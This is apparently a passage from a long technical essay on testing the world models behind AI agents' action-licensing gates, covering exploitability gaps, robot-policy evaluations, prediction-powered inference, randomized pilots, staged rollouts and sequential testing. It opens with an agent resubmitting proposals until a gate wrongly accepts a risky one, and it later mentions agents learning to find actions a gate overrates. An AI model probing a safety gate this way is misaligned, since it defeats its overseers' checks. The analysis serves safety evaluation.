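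An agent that revises its proposals until a gate accepts one is doing a similar search. Suppose every version of an action has a 10% risk of harm. The model's risk estimates have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the gate permits any action with an estimated risk below 5%. The gate will block about 95% of proposals. But an agent that keeps submitting new versions will get one through in about 21 attempts on average, and that version will still have a 10% risk of harm.

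The exploitability gap measures how far a model overrates actions chosen by optimizing against it:

exploitability gap = value the model predicts for the optimized policy − value the policy actually achieves

In the example of the 100 plans, the gap is about 25 points. Improving the model's average accuracy may not prevent serious failures, because the optimizer tends to find whatever errors remain. Yet Yu and colleagues found that essentially none of the forty works reported this gap. They recommend searching for the actions the model rates most highly, running a safe subset of them in the real environment or a trusted simulator, and comparing the results with the predictions.

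In a related check, Liu's team trained a policy inside a world model and, at three points during training, replayed its actions in a simulator from the same starting states. On a score that gives successes and failures equal weight, agreement between the model's predictions of success or failure and the simulator's results rose from 63% to 80% for the original model, and from 70% to 86% for the improved one. This is mildly reassuring, since agreement would probably have fallen if the policy had mainly been learning to exploit the model. But the check covered only one task and 50 rounds of training, and the score combines falsely predicted successes with missed ones, so it doesn't measure how much the model overestimated the policy.

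The team also tested each policy in 200 real-robot trials across four tasks. The initial policy succeeded in 31% of trials. Training inside the original world model raised this to 39%, and training inside the improved one raised it to 51%. This is good evidence that the model was useful for training, but a policy can improve on real robots and still have a large exploitability gap. If a model had predicted 80% success for the policy that achieved 51%, the gap would be 29 points. That might not matter to a developer who only wanted a better robot, but a gate that required 75% predicted success would have approved the policy by mistake.

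### Close matches, with reality and with simulators

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that trials in a world model closely matched real ones. They tested six general-purpose robot policies from a public leaderboard, using 90 matched sessions for each. For each session, the world model received the first camera view and the actions the policy had taken, and generated a video of the rest. The language model GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. Across the six policies, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

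That result is impressive, but the recorded actions may have made the test easier, because each policy chose them while watching the real scene. If the robot missed a cup and reached again, the recording includes the second reach, which is a clue that the first one failed. A gate has no such clue because it must predict the outcome before the robot acts.

A closed-loop test more closely resembles how a world model would be used to approve actions. The policy sees only generated images and chooses each action in response to them, so a small error can change the rest of the trial. For example, if the model shows an object rising after a missed grasp, the policy may try to carry an object it isn't holding.

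Tu's team also used their model to choose actions in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. At each decision, the model forecast the results of four candidate action sequences, another program scored the forecasts, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence. This raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%, a small gain given how well the model had ranked whole policies. The scoring program may be partly responsible, and the tasks differed from those used in the ranking test. Still, choosing between similar actions is probably much harder than ranking six policies of varying skill.

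Other studies compare a world model with a simulator instead of with reality. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in its world model and in LIBERO's physics simulator. The model was trained on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations. Such a match shows that a learned model can stand in for a hand-built simulator, but the simulator's own errors remain.

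*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator called RoboTwin as its reference. Four policies supplied 240 action sequences, ten for each of 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, and people judged the generated videos. The model's success rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model, and their rank correlation with the simulator's rates was 0.937. Its success counts were off by 17 in total, 9 too high and 8 too low. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall bias was 0.4 points, even though individual estimates were often off by 10 points or more. The team had trained the model on RoboTwin recordings, so the test doesn't show how it would do in an unfamiliar environment.

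### Why models overrate weak policies

Overestimating success is most dangerous when the policy is bad, and several models do this. Liu and colleagues ran successive versions of several policies in closed loop, inside world models and in the LIBERO simulator. The original model and an established one called Ctrl-World systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions. One policy version succeeded at a stove task in 42% of simulator trials. The original model predicted 58%, Ctrl-World 54% and the improved model 50%.

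The likely cause is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on few missed grasps may learn that an object rises whenever the gripper does. In the *DreamTrue* comparison, the line fitted to the baseline's predictions gave 8.7% success for a policy that never succeeded, because the baseline showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps.

Overestimates can grow when the scene changes. Liu's team moved a bowl about 6 to 11 centimetres outside its usual area and ran one fixed policy from 25 starting positions in each condition.

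| Task and bowl position | Success in the simulator | Original model's estimate | Improved model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, usual area | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, moved | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, usual area | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, moved | 68% | 88% | 76% |

On Task 1, the original model slightly underestimated success when the bowl was in its usual area. With the bowl elsewhere, it predicted 36% success for a policy that failed all 25 trials. Tests limited to the usual area would not have revealed this overestimate.

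Adding failed runs to the training data contributed to the improvement Liu and colleagues reported. Collecting real failures is expensive, though, so *DreamTrue* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* altered the recorded actions instead. No recording shows what the altered actions would have done, so the models in both papers were rewarded partly for producing physically plausible videos.

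In *DreamTrue*, this reduced the share of videos with visibly implausible interactions from 48% to 6% across 160 altered action sequences. But a plausible video can still show the wrong result. For example, a cup staying in the gripper and a cup slipping out may both look natural, though only one would really happen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the camera's view is blocked, their method may reward an outcome that looks right but is physically wrong.

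### What a high correlation leaves out

Most of these studies lead with a correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, but not whether they are equal. Suppose six policies really succeed 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and a model predicts 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model overrates the worst policy by 30 points. A model that predicted half the real rate of harm for every policy would also have a correlation of 1. The average error reported by Tu's and Li's teams is more informative for a gate with a fixed threshold.

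Pooling results from several tasks can also produce a high correlation for a world model that ranks policies wrongly. Suppose three policies try an easy task and a hard one.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, real success | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Easy task, predicted | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Hard task, real success | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Hard task, predicted | 25% | 20% | 15% |

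The model ranks the policies in reverse order on both tasks, but the correlation across all six pairs of numbers is 0.97 because the model correctly predicts which task is harder. The correlations in *GroundedDream* and the rank correlation in *DreamTrue* also pool tasks, so differences between tasks may account for part of their strength.

Small samples are another weakness. With six policies, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.983 runs from about 0.85 to almost 1, and it applies to future policies only if they resemble those six. Yu and colleagues warn that rankings are unstable when policies are few or perform about equally well.

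Rankings can also depend on the test conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot policies that succeeded 85% and 79% of the time at a simulated task that involved toggling a part. Under severe changes in lighting, one still succeeded 83% of the time and the other only 11%. A world model could reproduce the original scores perfectly and still fail to predict this difference.

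Success rates are even less informative about rare accidents. Suppose a policy breaks something in one session out of 200. Then 90 sessions have a 64% chance of including no breakage. Even if every breakage counts as a failed session, it lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point, much less than the average error of 2.4 points in the six-policy comparison. A world model that never showed anything breaking could therefore do as well on such a test as one that did. Ruling out accidents this rare takes far more trials.

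### Right totals, wrong failures

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison harder by calculating correlations within each task before averaging, and by checking how policies failed as well as how often. Their main experiment ran five policies in closed loop on 20 two-armed tasks, with RoboTwin as the reference and 50 runs per policy on each task. Experts sorted the failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. They also recorded the stage at which each run went wrong.

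The team reran the same policies in RoboTwin to measure how much the results vary by chance. The table compares that rerun with seven world models. The last column shows how many percentage points off each policy's rates of planning and execution errors were, on average.

| Evaluator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Error in failure frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin rerun | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 |
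| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 |

The rerun reached 0.942, so chance can't explain these results. Ctrl-World's 0.173 is far below the pooled correlations of 0.886 and 0.675 that Liu and colleagues measured for it with two families of policies. The simulators and tasks were different, but pooling probably explains some of the gap. DW05 was clearly the best at comparing success rates but gave almost no information about the stage at which different policies fail.

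A world model can show a policy failing at the wrong step, which could easily lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6% of runs and while placing it in 46%. For a gate, the type of failure can matter more than the total, since dropping a glass leaves broken glass on the floor and failing to reach it does not.

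Zhang's team also looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduce a policy's success. They found 60 pairs of conditions in which a slight difference in an object's position, angle or size changed the success rate by at least 30 points, then measured the simulator's rates again with new random seeds. They tested seven models on each pair, and the models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

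The team chose pairs at places where success in the simulator changes abruptly. This makes the models look somewhat worse, because a model that predicted the same abrupt change a few centimetres away would also appear to understate it. But a model used to approve actions has to be accurate about the exact scene being judged, and one that smooths over abrupt changes will be too optimistic just past the point where a policy stops working.

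### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

An inaccurate model can still be useful if the developer measures its error. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots in a system called SureSim. They sample situations from the range in which they want to evaluate the policy, run the policy on simulated copies of all of them, and choose some at random for real trials. The estimate is

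estimated success = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

The last term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average bias even if the developer doesn't know whether the friction, the lighting or something else caused it.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The developer repeats 50 of these situations on the real robot, with these results:

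| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 29 | 10 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 10 |

These 50 trials produce 39 successes in the simulator and 30 in reality. The rectifier is (30 − 39) / 50 = −18 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%.

The uncertainty comes from both terms. The difference between the real and simulated results is −1 in 10 trials, +1 in one trial and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 11/50 − 0.18² = 0.1876. The variance of a single simulated result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore

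√(0.1876/50 + 0.16/1,000) = 6.3 points

The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 6.9 points. Adding the thousand simulated runs improves the precision about as much as 11 more real trials would. Running a million simulations instead would lower the standard error only to 6.1 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 real trials.

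Badithela and colleagues report a similar reduction with SureSim, which needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach comparable bounds on performance, both for a policy trained on a single task and for one adapted to several. They used a conventional physics simulator, not a learned world model, and they describe one case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

A bad simulator can make the estimate less precise than using the real trials alone. Suppose the simulator had still given 39 successes in the paired trials, but its results had differed from the real ones in 19 trials instead of 11. The corrected estimate would still be 62%, but its standard error would be 8.4 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. SureSim has a hedged version that limits this risk by also calculating an interval from the real trials alone.

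The savings therefore depend on how well the simulator predicts individual trials, not just totals. If *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired trials, even unlimited simulation with optimal weighting can reduce the variance only to (1 − ρ²) times that of the real trials alone. In the example, *ρ* is 0.55, so simulation could replace at most about 30% of the real trials. Replacing 90% would require a *ρ* of about 0.95. The correlation of 0.983 in the six-policy study doesn't show that a model can come close to that value, because it was calculated from the policies' totals rather than from individual trials.

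The correction also applies only to the policy and the range of situations that the developer sampled. If an agent later searches for actions that the model overrates, the paired trials will contain few or none of them, and the rectifier will be too small.

Paired trials can also miss rare harm. If a policy does damage once in 1,000 runs, 50 real trials have a 95% chance of including no damage. If the simulator never shows any either, all the pairs agree, and the simple formula estimates the risk as zero with a standard error of zero. SureSim's intervals are designed to remain valid for small samples, so they would still allow for a substantial risk, and more simulated runs could not rule it out.

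## Randomized pilots and staged rollouts

A pilot is a limited trial on real patients, customers or files before wider deployment. If the developer assigns cases to the new action at random, the pilot measures the action's effect without a simulator or any assumption about why people took that action in the past. But real people bear the risk, and a pilot of ordinary size can easily miss harm that is rare or slow to appear.

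### What a coin flip does

In the drug example, doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases. If a coin flip decided instead, severity would not affect who got the drug, so about half the patients in each group would be severe cases. Age, wealth and every other characteristic would balance in the same way, including those nobody recorded. This is why software companies rely on A/B tests, which assign users at random to one of two versions. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) explains that random assignment removes confounding, so any systematic difference in outcomes comes from the difference between the versions.

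With 1,000 patients in each group, the expected result is 775 survivors with the drug and 700 without it, an effect of 7.5 points. The standard error is

√(0.775 × 0.225/1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 2.0 points

and the 95% interval runs from about 3.7 to 11.3 points. The groups may still differ somewhat by luck, but the interval allows for that, and a larger trial reduces it. The calculation does assume that treating one patient leaves the others' outcomes unchanged, which may stop being true at full scale.

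### Recording the prediction first

A pilot tests the world model as well as the action if the developer records the model's prediction beforehand, along with its interval, the outcome to measure and the number of cases. Without such a record, it is easy to find some outcome or group of patients for which the model turned out to be right. Once the results are in, the developer calculates

z = |observed effect − predicted effect| / √(SE²_observed + SE²_predicted)

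where SE is the standard error. If the prediction and its stated uncertainty are right, *z* exceeds 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The model trained without severity predicts an effect of −15 points, which is more than 11 standard errors from the pilot's result. A pilot with only 20 patients in each group would have an interval from about −20 to +35 points and could not refute that prediction. Agreement with a small pilot is therefore weak evidence for a model.

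Randomly assigning some agents to run with the gate and others without it shows whether the gate helps, but not whether the world model is right. Zhao's team found that even a gate with inverted predictions can raise an agent's safety score. To test the predictions, the developer has to randomly carry out some of the actions the model would permit and withhold others, then compare the difference in outcomes with the forecast.

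### One trial tests one action

A pilot of one kind of action doesn't test the model's predictions about other kinds, and a gate may have to approve or reject thousands of kinds. The developer can still check the model's predictions across all of them by testing a random sample. If the model mispredicts a share *q* of the interventions it would approve, the chance that *n* of them, drawn at random, all turn out as predicted is (1 − q)ⁿ. If all *n* do turn out as predicted, the 95% upper bound on the share mispredicted is the largest *q* for which this chance is at least 5%.

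| Interventions tested, all predicted correctly | Share that the model could still mispredict |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 20 successful trials, the model could still be wrong about up to one licensed intervention in seven. If one of the 20 goes wrong, that upper bound rises to about 22%. Testing only the 20 interventions that look safest gives no bound for the rest, and the bound stops applying if agents later propose different kinds of action.

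"Predicted correctly" also needs a careful definition. Even if a model's 95% intervals are exactly right, one result in 20 will fall outside them by chance on average, and all 20 will fall inside only 36% of the time. A better test for a gate is whether the harm stayed below the permitted limit. This test requires enough cases in each of the 20 trials.

### How many cases a pilot needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of cases in each arm (the group with the action and the group without it):

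n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

A trial needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² cases per arm, where *p* is the average of the two arms' harm rates and *d* is the difference between them. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. To detect a rise in harm from 1.0% to 1.2%, the developer needs 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.002², or about 43,500 cases per arm.

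| Harm without the action | Harm with it | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 2,400 |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,900 |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,500 |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 166,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 4.4 million |

Testing 20 interventions for a rise in harm rate from 1.0% to 1.2% would take 1.74 million cases. Few pilots are that large. A pilot with 5,000 cases per arm would detect this rise only about 16% of the time, yet at a million uses a day the rise would mean 2,000 additional harms daily. The usual mistake is to treat the lack of a significant result as evidence of safety. The developer should instead look at the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in harm rates. If both 5,000-case arms had a harm rate of exactly 1%, the data would still be compatible with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points.

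The same caution applies when a pilot has no failures, because after *n* failure-free cases the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand cases without an observed failure do not rule out as many as 3,000 failures a day. Even that bound assumes that the cases are independent, that later cases resemble them, and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

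### Using logged probabilities to shrink the trial

Off-policy methods can reduce these sample sizes when the new system mostly acts like the old one. Suppose a new gate changes the agent's action in 5% of cases and raises overall harm from 1.0% to 1.2%. The whole increase comes from those cases, where harm rises from, say, 1% to 5%. Harm in the other 95% only adds noise. The developer can record in both arms whether the gate would have changed the action, and count only the harm in those cases. The pilot then needs about 6,000 cases per arm instead of 43,500.

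Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, extend this idea to policies that choose actions with some probability. They multiply each outcome by

[π_new − π_old] / π_mix

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that each policy would have taken the recorded actions, and π_mix is their average, weighted by the size of the arms. The average of these products over all users estimates the improvement. If the policies are identical, every term is zero, and so is the estimate. An ordinary comparison of averages would still vary by chance. In simulations with ten possible actions, the best version of the method reduced the variance by a factor of 19 or more when the policies were close, about 3 when they were further apart, and less than 1.3 when they were very different.

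Unlike pure off-policy evaluation, this method still works when the policies have no actions in common. It then becomes the ordinary comparison between arms, because each arm still contains real results from its own policy. Its advantage over that comparison disappears on long tasks when the outcome comes only at the end. Two policies that differ in 2% of choices at each step will make all the same choices in fewer than 2% of 200-step tasks. Using estimated action probabilities can also bias the result, so Sakhi and colleagues developed a more cautious version for systems that don't log the true probabilities.

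Konishi and colleagues simulated a choice between two fairly similar algorithms, and the ordinary A/B comparison picked the worse one in 27% of trials. Importance weighting, applied only to logs from one of the algorithms, picked the worse one in 9%, even though its estimate of each algorithm was less precise. Both estimates came from the same data, so their errors tended to go in the same direction and cancel in the difference. Paired runs in a sandbox benefit from shared random events for the same reason. The team then designed an estimator that creates this correlation within an A/B test by comparing each algorithm with a hypothetical one halfway between them. On real video-recommendation logs, it matched the error rate of existing methods with half the A/B data.

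This is useful for choosing between two versions of a gate. But deciding whether a gate is safe enough depends on the actual rate of harm, which the ordinary average measured more precisely in Konishi's simulation, so old logs aren't necessarily better than a trial for that decision.

### From shadow operation to full release

In a staged rollout, the developer releases a system to growing shares of users and checks the results before each increase. It often begins with shadow operation, in which the new system receives real inputs and logs its decisions, but only the old system's decisions take effect. For a licensing gate, this shows how often it would block an action, how long it takes to decide and whether it crashes. It can't show what would happen after actions that only the new gate would permit, because nobody takes them. The developer can compare the world model's forecasts with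 the results of actions taken under the old system, but the confounded drug model would also pass this observational test.

The next stage is a canary test, in which a small random share of users gets the new version. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how Netflix tests its streaming software this way, with a second small random group kept on the existing version as a control. They argue that such tests are necessary because a test environment that fully reproduces real use is difficult and perhaps impossible to build.

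Before the rollout starts, the developer has to decide what the results must show before more users get the new version, what result will stop the rollout, and how to return users to the old version (a rollback). Writing these decisions down in advance matters because a team that has announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

The choice of measurement also matters. Netflix monitors the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged but lengthen the longest delays, which would hurt people with slow connections most. Lindon's team therefore test for a difference anywhere in the distribution of delays. Similarly, a gate that prevents many small harms but permits a few large ones may improve the average outcome while making the worst cases worse.

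*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), a paper on monitoring counts of events such as software errors, points out that users in a canary test still experience any fault, so the test should end as soon as the data reveal one. The developer also has to decide how many people to expose at each stage.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives an algorithm for choosing the size of each stage. The developer sets a budget for the total harm the rollout may cause and a tolerance for the chance of exceeding it. A 5% tolerance split equally across ten stages allows each stage about a 0.5% chance of exceeding the budget. Before each stage, the algorithm uses all the results so far to estimate how bad the effect could plausibly be, then chooses the largest group that keeps the risk within that stage's limit.

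A simplified case shows why the stages grow. Suppose the budget is 100 additional harms, and at first the developer can't rule out 2 additional harms per 100 users. The first stage can then include at most 5,000 users. If that stage causes 20 additional harms and the results show that the rate is at most 0.5 per 100 users, the remaining budget of 80 allows 16,000 users in the next stage.

In 5,000 simulated rollouts with a tolerance of 5%, the algorithm went over budget about 1.2% of the time. It did about equally well in four settings, including one with many extreme outcomes. In a fifth, the effect got worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk because it had chosen each group's size from earlier, milder results. This is a serious limitation for a gate, since agents may get better at finding actions that it wrongly permits. The algorithm also stops at half the users,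 where the comparison is most informative, so it doesn't limit the risk of expanding from half to all.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

People who run a rollout often want to look at the results every day. A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if they look once, at a time fixed in advance. Each further look is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. The false-alarm rate is about 14% for five evenly spaced looks and about 19% for ten, and it keeps rising with more. Five independent looks would have a higher rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but in a rollout the later looks include the data from earlier ones.

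Lindon's team simulated an extreme case by comparing two identical systems 100 times, testing for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per system. Two standard tests raised 57 and 64 false alarms, while the sequential test that Netflix now uses raised none.

That test relies on a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. A simple way to build one is to divide the 5% allowance for error among all possible checks, giving the nth check a share proportional to 1/n². The first check gets 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34%, and so on. Netflix uses a formula that gives narrower intervals with the same guarantee.

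The developer can then check the results at any time and stop for any reason. Lindon and colleagues pair the rule for stopping on harm with a rule for accepting the new version once the whole interval lies within a tolerance set in advance. The acceptance rule is at least as important for safety, because repeated checks with an ordinary test also produce false reassurance if the team expands the rollout the first time the results look good.

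In one Netflix case, a new version increased the delay before films started, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The company's earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), which also analyses a streaming canary test, shows that adjusting for measurements taken before the test speeds up detection further.

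Adobe's testing platform offers confidence sequences to its customers. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,089 real tests from the platform. An ordinary test with continuous monitoring found a significant difference in 901 of them. The confidence sequence, which is stricter, did not find one in 308 of those 901, about a third. Some of the 308 may have been real effects that needed more data, since the true effects are unknown.

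Continuous monitoring requires wider intervals. By Maharaj's estimate, a confidence sequence needs two to three times as many cases to detect an effect as an ordinary test with a correctly planned sample size. For a rise in harm from 1.0% to 1.2%, that means roughly 90,000 to 130,000 cases per arm. Most developers should accept the larger sample for safety monitoring, because large harms still show up early and the extra cases matter mainly for detecting small ones. Adobe's version is only approximately valid until samples are large, so developers should be cautious about using it for harms so rare that only a few occur in a whole stage.

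### A permanent random share

Once a gate reaches every user, its decisions affect the data. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to decide who gets preventive treatment. High-risk patients get treated and do well, so a new model trained on their records predicts that such patients are at low risk. If the hospital switches to the new model, these patients may lose the treatment that kept them well.

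Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose setting aside part of the population whose treatment never depends on the model's score. Records from this group can be used to update the model without the bias that score-guided treatment causes. A larger group makes the updated score more accurate, but more people miss the benefit of the current one. The team developed ways to estimate the best size and tried them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

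A licensing gate's data also lacks what would have happened after the actions it blocked. The developer can collect some of this data by letting a small random share of blocked actions go ahead and recording the probability of each choice. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions a day, the gate blocks 2% of them, and the developer lets through 1% of the blocked ones. That gives 200 observations a day, or 6,000 a month. If none of the 6,000 caused harm, the harm rate among blocked actions would be below 0.05%, and the gate would probably be too strict. Letting blocked actions through is acceptable only when their possible harm is small. When it is larger, the developer can still randomize among actions that the gate already permits.

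Recorded probabilities also provide the overlap that off-policy evaluation needs, so later policies can be tested on the log. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) used data from completed A/B tests to rank new policies before deployment. In their synthetic data, policies that took account of each person's characteristics did better than fixed assignment when the treatment's effect varied between people, but offered little benefit otherwise. Their online check used a simulator with the same reward probabilities that had generated the data, so they describe it as a best case. Keeping a random share after release would also show whether the effects had changed since the original test.

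### Random stages and chosen users

Companies sometimes limit a release for reasons other than running an experiment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of chosen organizations: launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model before attackers had anything similar.

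The release did have stages. The system card, a technical report on the model, describes a 24-hour alignment review of an early version before it was widely used inside Anthropic. This was the first time the company had required such a review. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic.

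Choosing the users makes more sense for limiting harm than drawing them at random. A random 1% of the public would include some people who wanted to attack computer systems, and one of them might be enough to cause a disaster. But a chosen group provides much weaker evidence about wider release. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which shows that the model is useful to skilled defenders. Because Anthropic picked partners who were unlikely to misuse the model, their use doesn't show how often the general public would misuse it. Even if the roughly 200 organizations had been a random sample, finding no misuse among them would still be consistent with a misuse rate of up to 1.5%.

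There was also no control group, so it's hard to say how many of the flaws the partners would have found with other tools. A developer could add some randomization without giving access to anyone unsuitable. If 150 organizations qualify, the developer could choose by lottery which 75 start in the first month, then compare how many flaws each half fixes. The result would apply only to organizations like those 150.

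Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, rather than treat the trial as a step towards releasing the same model to everyone. This limits the damage if the safeguards fail, but it doesn't show whether safeguards that work on a weaker model will also work on a stronger one.

### Harm that comes late or can't be undone

Netflix can detect a playback fault in seconds because the effect is immediate. Suppose a harm appears 30 days after the action, and a developer expands a rollout every week, from 1% of users to 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100%. The rollout will pass every check and reach everyone by day 28, two days before the first harm appears.

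Developers can catch more delayed harm by waiting longer at each stage. If the delay before a harm appears follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, a developer will see only 21% of the harm after a week, but 95% after 90 days. A developer who sees two harms after a week should therefore expect about eight more from the same users. Early warning signs can shorten the wait, but only if good evidence shows that they predict the harm.

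The control group also has to last long enough for delayed harm to appear. If its members move to the new system at the next stage, nobody can compare the two groups a month later. A permanent holdout solves this problem, but the budget method of Li and colleagues doesn't, because it underestimates the effect when some harm hasn't appeared yet and will then expand the rollout too quickly.

Rolling back to the old software can't undo some harms, such as the exposure of private identifiers that strangers have already copied. The developer can sometimes make the action reversible during the pilot, for example by holding each report for a day before publication so that a person can cancel it. This reduces the risk, but the pilot then provides less evidence about what happens when reports go out immediately.

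A pilot of any size is a poor test for a catastrophe that nobody could tolerate even once. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, a pilot of 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of causing it. If the pilot doesn't cause it, the developer learns only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate. At a million uses a day, the true rate would mean 100 catastrophes a day.

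## How full deployment changes the system that was tested

A pilot leaves most of the system unchanged. If an app sends 1% of drivers down a new route, traffic still depends almost entirely on the other 99%, and if one ward adopts a new treatment rule, the rest of the hospital absorbs the effects. Full deployment changes the rest of the system too. Even a randomized pilot with unlimited cases can therefore misestimate the effect of full deployment, including whether it helps or harms.

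Full deployment can change the system through interference, where one unit's outcome depends on the treatment other units get. For example, a vaccinated person is less likely to infect a neighbour, and a seller who cuts prices takes customers from other sellers. Deployment can also change the system through performativity, because people may react more strongly to a model the more widely it is used. An attacker has much more reason to study a gate that protects all of a company's customers than one that protects 1% of them.

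### Two roads

Every driver in a small town takes the main road to work until an app starts sending some of them down a side road. If the app sends a share *f* of drivers, the trip takes 15 + 40*f* minutes on the side road and 40 − 20*f* minutes on the main road. The side road is narrow, so traffic slows quickly as it fills.

In a pilot, an app sends a random 1% of drivers to the side road. They take 15.4 minutes and everyone else takes 39.8, a saving of 24.4 minutes. The randomization is sound, and a longer pilot would show the same saving. But if the app sends everyone to the side road, the average trip rises from 40 minutes to 55.

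| Share sent to the side road | Side road | Main road | Saving for those sent | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 1% | 15.4 | 39.8 | 24.4 | 39.6 |
| 20% | 23 | 36 | 13 | 33.4 |
| 37.5% | 30 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 31.6 |
| 50% | 35 | 30 | −5 | 32.5 |
| 75% | 45 | 25 | −20 | 40 |
| 100% | 55 | 20 | −35 | 55 |

(Where a road is empty, the table gives the time for a single driver who used it.)

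The fourth column shows the treated-control contrast, which compares two groups of drivers on the same day. The decision about full deployment depends on the total treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone gets the treatment minus the average if nobody does. Here that is 55 − 40 = 15 extra minutes.

The pilot's result is correct, but for a narrower question. As *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains, a trial that treats half its participants estimates the effect of treating one person, averaged over the ways of treating exactly half. In the town, such a trial would show that the side road adds 5 minutes to drivers' trips, even though the average driver is 7.5 minutes better off than before the app existed. The contrast can therefore make the app look worse than it is, as well as better. A permanent holdout doesn't solve this.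 If 99% of drivers used the side road and 1% stayed on the main road, the contrast would be 34.4 minutes, more than twice the true harm.

A gate that relied on the 1% pilot would approve every driver's request to switch roads, and no single approval would look wrong. Thousands of AI agents could overload a cheap server or supplier in the same way if they shared a gate that predicted the result of each agent's move by assuming the other agents wouldn't move.

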